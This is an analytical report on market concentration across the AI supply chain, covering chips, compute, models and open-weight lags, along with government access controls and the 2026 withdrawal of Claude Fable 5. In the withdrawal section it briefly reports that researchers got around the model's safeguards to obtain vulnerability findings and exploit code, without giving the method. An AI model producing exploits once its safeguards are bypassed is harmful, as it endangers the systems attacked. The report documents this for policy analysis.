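Owning several layers can make a product better as well as cheaper. FTC staff found that cloud companies and developers were designing chips together, and one participant estimated that this had improved the chips' performance for their price. A developer may also invest more in infrastructure if it can profit from its own application. For that reason, Besanson concludes that forcing a developer to give every application exactly equal service would not be best for society.

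Xu and colleagues examine the costs and benefits of a merger in a revised version of their paper from November 2026. They consider a developer that supplies one application company, which gains experience with the developer's model before a second developer arrives. If the first developer and the application company merge, the fee between them disappears, so the application company does more to adapt the model and learns more about it. But the merged company is committed to its own model, even if the newcomer's would be cheaper to adapt.

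The merger raises the companies' joint profit, the benefit to users and total welfare if the experience greatly reduces the cost of adapting the same developer's next model, but it can lower all three if the experience helps only a little.

Many applications probably fall into the second group, because prompts and harnesses often work reasonably well with another company's model. A company that trains a model as heavily as Cursor did may be closer to the first group, although it has to repeat much of the training for each new base model.

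Besanson assumes many applications but only one developer, so an application can't choose between competing models. Xu and colleagues assume two developers but only one application, so a merged company has no rival application to disadvantage. Neither paper can show whether a particular merger would do more good than harm.

The assumption that the new owner uses only its own model also doesn't have to hold in actual mergers. SpaceX now owns Cursor but still sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through it. SpaceX can remove the second markup on Grok and still offer customers a choice of models, as long as OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to supply a competitor.

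## How concentrated the capacity is, by different measures

A supplier that treats its rivals badly does less harm if they have plenty of other suppliers. How many they have depends heavily on the measure. The model layer looks fairly competitive by usage on one popular marketplace, but five companies own most of the world's AI chips. Neither figure directly measures how many organisations could run a frontier model.

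### The HHI

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share of a market:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

A market split evenly among four companies, with 25% each, has an HHI of 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one company grows to 70% and the others shrink to 10% each, the HHI rises to 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. A market with a single supplier has an HHI of 10,000.

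Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would have the same score. The result is four in the first market and about 1.9 after the change. US competition agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized companies.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts several layers of the AI supply chain on this scale, with figures as of July 2026:

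| Market | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

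The packaging step joins a chip's logic to its memory. Its concentration score is the square of TSMC's 90% share. The other suppliers could add at most 100 points, so the estimate's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the 90% figure is right.

ASML makes all the circuit-printing machines, but once a chip is in a data centre, the company has little influence over who runs a model on it. Its monopoly is therefore a poor guide to how many organisations can run a model. Akimitsu argues that the public debate about competition in AI concentrates on the wrong end of the supply chain, which is a fair point about how many chips the world can make.

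The HHI also depends on which chips are counted as part of the market. Akimitsu puts one company's share of AI accelerators, presumably Nvidia's, at 86%, which by itself would contribute about 7,400 points. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip.) All chipmakers had sold about 20 million, so Nvidia's share was about 65%, which would contribute about 4,200 points. Most of the difference probably comes from the TPUs that Google makes for its own data centres, since figures for chip sales often leave them out.

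### Tokens and releases

The figure for model usage comes from OpenRouter alone, on a single day in July. The main attraction of a router is the ease of switching, so its customers probably spread their spending more widely than others do. OpenRouter's figures also leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and direct contracts with developers.

A lot of traffic goes elsewhere. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

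Counting tokens also gives a token from a cheap model the same weight as one from an expensive model. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, and American developers for 33%. If the American models cost ten times as much per token, they would account for about 83% of spending. The shares also appear to be grouped by developer. If so, the seven companies that were selling Kimi K3 within days of its release would count as one supplier.

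Akimitsu also gives an HHI of about 490 for developers in 2025, equivalent to about 20 companies of equal size. This is based on the number of frontier models each organisation released, using Epoch AI's data. The data includes 164 such models for that year, too many for all of them to have been among the best available. A developer that releases ten minor versions counts for more than one that releases two leading models, and a release doesn't show that the developer has enough chips to serve its model to many people. Probably far fewer than 20 organisations can operate at the frontier.

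### Companies and countries

The model layer looks much more concentrated by country than by company. Akimitsu's country index, based on the same releases, rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an HHI of about 4,000, equivalent to 2.5 countries with equal shares. The concentration is real, but the recent jump may not be, because the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of the year.

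Counting chips gives a very different balance between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be significant, and one estimate puts it at over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, but closing the gap with the American hyperscalers would take millions.

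China is therefore slightly ahead in releases, well ahead on one router and very far behind in chips. These figures are compatible because American hosts can run Chinese open-weight models on American-owned chips.

### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI starts its ownership estimates from chipmakers' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news coverage. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit operations. Epoch AI acknowledges that its count may include some chips that are still with a server assembler or waiting to be installed. Peak speed is also only a rough guide to how well a chip runs a particular model.

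By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 25% and Meta roughly 10%. Assuming that none of the other three had more than Google, the five together contribute between about 1,150 and 1,500 points to the HHI, depending on how those three divided the remaining 36%. Chip ownership therefore probably falls short of what US agencies call highly concentrated.

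Many of these chips are for rent, so owners and users are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five American developers were using at the end of 2025, for research and training as well as inference:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90% interval |
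|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind these rows varies a lot in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which Epoch AI converted to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives nearly the same number of chips, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main source is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its competitor looked.

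The Google DeepMind estimate involves more guesswork. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were installed and running. It then assumes that DeepMind's research and models used 46% of those:

$$4.98 \times 0.69 \times 0.46 \approx 1.58 \text{ million}$$

The 46% could plausibly be between 32% and 67%, because Google doesn't disclose how much capacity it uses for advertising and other products. Meta's figure is also uncertain because its recommendation systems for posts and advertisements need large numbers of AI chips. Epoch AI describes its own estimate of the split as pretty rough.

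It isn't always clear who the user is, either. Epoch AI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. It includes the chips cloud companies use to run Claude, because Anthropic does pay for those. Counting Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%, but OpenAI can't move them to research or to another customer.

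The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation worldwide if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used about 38% of the total in the first case and about half in the second. Epoch AI concludes that the share was probably under half.

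How concentrated the developers look depends on how the market is defined. Their shares of the world's 16 million add only about 325 points to the HHI. If the market includes only these five developers, the HHI is about 2,200, which is above the US threshold and equivalent to 4.5 companies of equal size. The wider market is better for judging whether other organisations can get chips at all, and the narrower one for judging how many can keep training models at the frontier.

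Organisations outside the leading developers use the rest of the world's AI chips for purposes including recommendation systems, video generation, biology and open-weight language models. Running one copy of a large open-weight model takes a tiny part of this capacity. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, and 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips equal about 160 H100s, or 0.001% of the world total. An organisation's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor guide to whether it can run such a model, but a much better guide to whether it could train the next one or serve hundreds of millions of people.

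The leading developers' share has been growing. OpenAI's computing capacity increased about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, or roughly fourfold a year, while the world's capacity roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's capacity and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

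That is an illustration, not a forecast. Revenue growth might slow, or cloud companies might prefer to keep other customers. Once two developers use most of the world's chips, they also can't keep growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that continuing at the same pace after that would require spending on AI chips and data centres, which is already approaching $1 trillion, to more than double every year.

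### Counting relationships

Market shares don't show which companies depend on one another. Cen and colleagues tried to map these dependencies by searching the web, month by month, for news about 36 model developers between November 2022 and October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the main dataset has 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 ties, such as investments, partnerships and supply contracts. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and found one error, though they couldn't check four against the source.

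Google has the most ties of the main types, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The search started from model developers, so these companies were likely to rank highly. Ranking organisations by how far up the supply chain they sit puts TSMC first and US federal agencies near the bottom.

Nvidia shows the clearest sign of being a chokepoint. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort organisations into clusters whose members deal mainly with each other, then counted each organisation's partners in other clusters. In computing and hardware, Nvidia had 165 such partners, followed by AMD with 48. A failure at Nvidia would therefore reach many otherwise separate groups of companies, most of which have no equally well-connected alternative.

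Cen and colleagues also calculate an HHI from each company's share of the documented ties. On the usual scale, it is about 540 for computing and hardware and 360 for models, equivalent to 18 and 28 companies with equal shares. These scores are far below Akimitsu's for chips because they measure something different. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon and a small company's chatbot trial can each count as one tie in a given month. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would raise the scores.

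The paper concludes that concentration is rising, but not all of its measures support this. The share of ties held by the top 10% of companies has risen since 2023, as has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. However, the number of equal-sized companies implied by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) has also risen, which means that the HHI has fallen, indicating lower concentration.

The HHI can fall while inequality rises if many small companies enter a market. Suppose that four companies have 25% each, and that a few years later five have 19% each and 50 newcomers have 0.1% each. The HHI falls from 2,500 to about 1,800, although the companies' shares have gone from equal to very unequal. Something similar may be happening in AI, with a few more large companies and many more small ones. An increase in press coverage of small companies could also produce this pattern in the data.

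### How far behind open-weight models are

For an organisation that can't train a frontier model, the most useful measure may be how long it has to wait for an open-weight model as good as the current frontier. The usual estimate is the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open-weight model.

Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. The uncertainty for a single model is large, however. The interval around K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the central estimate for GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. Averages over several models are more reliable.

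Most of the estimates below are from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The July estimate is from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Published | What the tests measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking and other cyber skills (AISI) | 4–7 months |
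| September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The average lag in general capability changed by only one month between the first two estimates, which is too little to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. This suggests that open-weight models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

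AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't show that it has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests on different models. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

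Cloutier and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, are more confident that open models are catching up. They measured how long an open-weight model took to match the first leading closed model of each new kind. It took about eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and under five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the catching-up time has halved with each era, though three eras are very little evidence for a trend. Their finding is also compatible with a steady average lag, because closed developers keep releasing better models while others are copying the first one.

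The choice of benchmark matters a lot. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5, which came out only weeks earlier, on Cloutier and colleagues' combined score for agents, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They suggest that Anthropic has built better products around its model, and that developers can train specifically for public benchmarks. A model that is a few weeks behind on a benchmark can therefore be further behind in practice.

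### The delay before release

All of these estimates measure from a closed model's release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be about 114 days before it released Fable 5 to the public.

Suppose that a closed developer finishes a model, waits 114 days to release it, and sees an open-weight model match it four months after that. Outsiders then get the capability nearly eight months after the developer did, although the published lag is only four. In the meantime the developer can use its model for research, or give it to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The published lag therefore underestimates how far ahead the leading developers are. (It may not underestimate how far behind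 the open-weight developers are, because they also finish their models some time before they release them.)

Organisations that adapt an open-weight model have to wait even longer. Cursor released Composer 2.5 almost four months after Moonshot released the model it was based on, and developers of closed models released newer ones in the meantime.

Companies choosing a model care about price as well as the lag, and open models can be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at list prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. At that price, many companies would accept a model that is a few months behind, but a company defending itself against attackers who have the newest model might not.

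### Why the number of developers might fall

Even if the model layer is fairly competitive now, it may not stay that way. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Korinek and Vipra argue that it inherently tends towards concentration. According to Akimitsu's summary, they attribute this to economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent.

Economies of scale mean that each unit costs less to supply as a company sells more. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $2 per million tokens to serve. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens spends $4 per million, half of it on training. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales spends $22 per million. The larger developer can charge $5 per million and make a profit, while the rival would lose $17 on every million tokens it sold at that price.

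Large developers also benefit from economies of scope, which means that one company can make several products together for less than separate companies could. The same model can run a chatbot, a coding agent and a research tool, and the same researchers and training data contribute to all of them. A company that sells only a coding agent has to recover a similar training cost from fewer customers.

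These advantages don't necessarily lead to a single winner. If developers together earn $100 billion a year after inference costs, and each must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support five of them. If the market doubles and the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't change, it can support ten. But developers may respond to a larger market by spending more on training to keep their models ahead, and if that doubles the cost too, the market can still support only five. OpenAI's 17-fold growth in computing is consistent with this second possibility, since about half of its capacity in 2025 went to research and training.

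The argument is much weaker for companies that only run models. A fairly small company can serve Kimi K3 because it didn't have to pay for the training. But some company has to keep paying to train new open-weight models, and it faces the same economies of scale as any other developer. If Moonshot and the few others like it stopped publishing weights, as Meta did with its leading models, the hosts could keep running the models they already had but would fall steadily further behind.

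The capacity to run smaller models is less concentrated. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. This greatly increases the number of people who can run a useful model, although frontier models have improved further by then.

### Who can do what

The groups in this table overlap. Google, for example, develops models and also hosts other companies' models. "Open models" means the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

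| Organisation | Operate | Secure | Adapt | What widens or narrows the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Their own newest models, often on rented chips | Control access and monitor use, but may not keep out the most capable states | Any part of their own models | Narrows: training costs rise, and the leaders' computing capacity grows faster than the world's |
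| Hyperscalers that host closed models | Yes, with software and repairs from the developer | Guard the machines; often depend on the developer to detect misuse | Only as the developer allows | Widens: developers sell through several clouds. Narrows: five companies own a growing share of chips |
| Leading open-weight developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek | Yes, but sometimes short of chips | Only until they publish the weights | Any part of their own models | Widens: they match a given closed model sooner. Narrows: few can pay for training, and some stop publishing |
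| Specialised hosts, such as Fireworks | Open models, for many customers | Protect customers' data and filter requests on their own service | Yes, within the licence | Widens: free serving software supports new models on the first day. Narrows: chip rents rise |
| Application companies that train heavily, such as Cursor | Open models, usually through a host | Can keep their adapted weights private | Yes, but must repeat the training for each new base | Widens: they can rent training services. Narrows: few have enough chips, data and specialists |
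| Other large companies | One copy of an open model, if they can keep it busy or have another reason to run it | Can keep their data on their own machines | Prompts, tools and light fine-tuning | Widens: smaller models improve. Narrows: the largest open models need more memory, and self-hosting often costs more than an API |

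## Governments and public bodies as operators

A government with enough money and chips can join several of these groups. It has five main ways to do so, and each leaves it dependent on somebody else.

| Route | Example | Scale | Distance from the frontier | Chips | Next model from | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on a government machine | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, August 2025 | 2,560 chips | One generation | Nvidia | OpenAI | The laboratory |
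| Closed model on disconnected servers | Google's Gemini, August 2025 | Set by the customer | Small, if somebody keeps it updated | Nvidia | Google | Google or a partner |
| Open weights | K2-Think, United Arab Emirates, September 2025 | 32 billion weights | Large in general ability | Cerebras | Alibaba, for the base | A university and a technology company |
| Publicly built model | Apertus, Switzerland, September 2025 | 70 billion weights | More than a year | Nvidia | The universities that built it | The universities and outside hosts |
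| Public computing | EU gigafactories, announced February 2025 | About 100,000 chips per site | Depends on the model | Probably mostly Nvidia | Whoever trains there | Groups of companies and public bodies |

### Closed weights on government machines

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would deploy the model with Microsoft, and two other weapons laboratories would share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in late August that o3 was running on Venado, which the laboratory had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages.

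So a developer can let its closed weights leave commercial data centres if it trusts the customer enough. Venado's 2,560 chips are each roughly equivalent to an H100, so the machine has about 0.15% of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is plenty to run a model for a few thousand scientists, but far too little to train its successor.

The model was also slightly out of date when the deal was announced, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. A copy of o3 on a disconnected machine will still work after OpenAI retires the model from its API, so the laboratory could keep using it if its contract allows. It needs OpenAI to deliver anything newer.

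Google sells a more standardised version of the same idea. Since August 2025 it has offered its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a set of servers that can run in a customer's building with no connection to Google or the internet. The servers use Nvidia chips with confidential computing to hide the weights from the customer. Google can't switch off a disconnected server remotely, but someone has to update and repair it in person, so the model will tend to fall behind the public version.

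Some European companies have chosen a looser arrangement. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that in May 2026 the French company Thales signed a deal with Google's cloud business for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and Spain's Telefónica signed a similar deal for Spain. Such deals can put local companies in charge of the service, but it still runs on American technology.

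### Open weights on national machines

A government doesn't need the developer's trust to use a model with open weights. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen. K2-Think can run on one server and has about a ninetieth as many weights as Kimi K3.

Governments could run much stronger models than this. NVIDIA's recipe for Kimi K3 uses 32 H200s, and each of Venado's chips has about two-thirds of an H200's memory, so Venado could hold around 50 copies. A government would have to provide the engineers and keep the serving software up to date. It would also depend on Alibaba or Moonshot to publish a better model, though neither company could take back a model the government already had.

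### Apertus and public computing

Switzerland has its own model, Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, training data and code. They trained the model on Alps, a public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. It performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024.

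The scale of training explains much of the gap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and the larger Apertus model read 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

A cluster of 4,096 H100 chips would need about 45 days to do the arithmetic, assuming a reasonable rate of 400 trillion operations per second per chip. All the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do it in two and a half hours, if the work could be spread perfectly.

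Apertus is more useful for research than its scores suggest. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that universities without industrial-scale computing can study small models but often can't reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Free credits from cloud companies help, but may steer researchers towards work that suits those companies' platforms. Outsiders can check Apertus's data and repeat parts of its training. They can't use it to test claims about GPT-6.2 Astra, but the project keeps people who know how to train a large model working in public institutions.

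In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to provide more computing through up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If the chips were as powerful as Nvidia's GB200s, five sites would together equal about 1.25 million H100s, slightly more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. But many users would share this computing, and the leading developers will have far more by the time all five sites are open. Anthropic alone has promised to spend at least $276 billion with three cloud companies.

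India has a similar shortage. In an April 2026 editorial, the Indian newspaper Financial Express complained that startups there had little access to large-scale domestic computing and relied on a few foreign clouds. It called for public or part-public infrastructure. Such infrastructure would let more organisations train and run models, but the chips would still come from the same few suppliers.

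### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also decide who else gets to use a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners. Amazon's researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Accounts of the next few days differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. It also reports that Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites an unnamed White House official who said the government acted only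 after "begging them for hours" to cooperate.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, including Americans', but kept its other models available.

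The order may have made the flaw harder to fix, because it also applied to Anthropic's own staff. According to Lawfare, up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many of them are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover, but Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

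Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened next. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to reconnect those services.

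The Atlantic Council reports that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had also accepted conditions requiring it to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations.

The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic's view of the flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the capability was not unique to Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government may have had reasons it didn't publish. Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* mentions reports that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

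### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export controls normally apply to goods, software and technical information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it covered foreign nationals from all countries.

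American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. Under Commerce Department guidance, potential access alone isn't a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the scope of its rules.

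Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can reconstruct some of a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules don't count giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind.

Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed for, say, a cyberattack. That argument might justify blocking such answers, but the letter named the models themselves. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

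A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. The legal question made little difference to customers, because Anthropic had to comply within hours and a court would have taken much longer. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the order carried criminal penalties.

### What customers did

Most customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), IO+ expected little immediate economic damage, since the models were only days old and probably no European company had built its business on them. Business Standard reports that Indian developers had only just started experimenting with them. A shutdown of every Claude model would have been much more disruptive.

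Gartner, a consultancy, advised customers not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback. It told them to choose a replacement for each task according to the risk, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate a worse or differently behaving model. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence of how many customers followed it.

There is also no clear sign of a rush to open weights. The four most-used models on OpenRouter that week were Chinese, according to Fortune (2026), but the order came only at the end of the week, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. Among Ramp's customers that paid for AI, the share paying for platforms that host open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Lower prices could explain that increase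 just as well.

Opinions changed faster than purchases. Dagens' *Europe's AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that the technical director of BullWall, a Danish security company, had lost some confidence in foreign AI services. But Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of full sovereignty.

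### Voluntary review, or a licence?

The government was already preparing a gentler procedure when it sent the letter. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models before release. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains how it works. A developer submits a model, and officials use a classified test of its hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government gets access to the model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The government also helps choose those partners, but the order doesn't specify how.

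Leading AI companies reviewed the finished framework at the White House in early August, but the administration didn't publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models and limits access to them during the review, apparently even for the developer's own employees. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework doesn't restrict open models after release.

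This exemption spares open-weight developers a month's delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that the U.S. government worries about most.

The order says that it doesn't create a licensing requirement, but Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives Conner's reasoning in more detail. It was published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where Conner works.

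Ten days after promising a voluntary system, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly approved a general release. After this sequence, a developer can't safely treat the next request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

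CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that a mandatory scheme would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one without it. This argument gives good reason to doubt that the system is lawful, but it doesn't show that developers are free to ignore it. OpenAI complied without going to court, though it said in a statement quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

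Conner is probably right about the effect on developers. The arrangement is in one respect harder on them than an ordinary licence, because they can't read the criteria and have no clear way to appeal. But the delay has been short so far. GPT-5.6 was reportedly approved twelve days after its limited launch. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to set the terms and courts to review each decision.

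Foreign governments have an additional problem because they can't vote for Congress or easily influence the choice of trusted partners. Conner asks whether the secret framework allows developers to share their models with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the order issued three days after the release made no exception for allies.

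### Owning the layers or being able to switch

For other countries, the shutdown strengthened the case for owning more of the system. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that a country can be disconnected from infrastructure that others control, and the European Commission called the episode an example of why Europe needs technological sovereignty. Both reactions appear in *Who controls access to AI?* (2026), an opinion article in the South Korean newspaper The Dong-Ilbo. Denmark's digital minister, Christina Egelund, said her country had been naive to buy into platforms it doesn't control.

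Owning every layer isn't realistic for any of these countries. Even the United States relies on Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML for its best chips. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) considers four futures for the AI market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much they cost to build. Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four. In the future where models are cheap and interchangeable, Europe no longer suffers from its lack of leading developers, but still runs its AI on foreign hardware and American clouds.

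Gahntz therefore recommends measures that would help in most of the futures, including interoperability, lower costs of switching between clouds and strategic use of public procurement. These measures are much cheaper than building everything, and they let a country use the best model available. The US Defense Department followed a similar approach when it replaced Claude with models from several developers.

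The same approach gives a foreign government less protection. A Danish ministry that can switch from Claude to GPT is protected from a dispute with Anthropic, but the US government could restrict both models at once. The Dong-A Ilbo makes this point about South Korea, which it says needs models from more than one country as well as more than one company. It also calls for domestic models for defence and other sensitive work. Its other recommendation is a Korean product that other countries can't do without, as the Netherlands has in ASML, but few countries can manage this.

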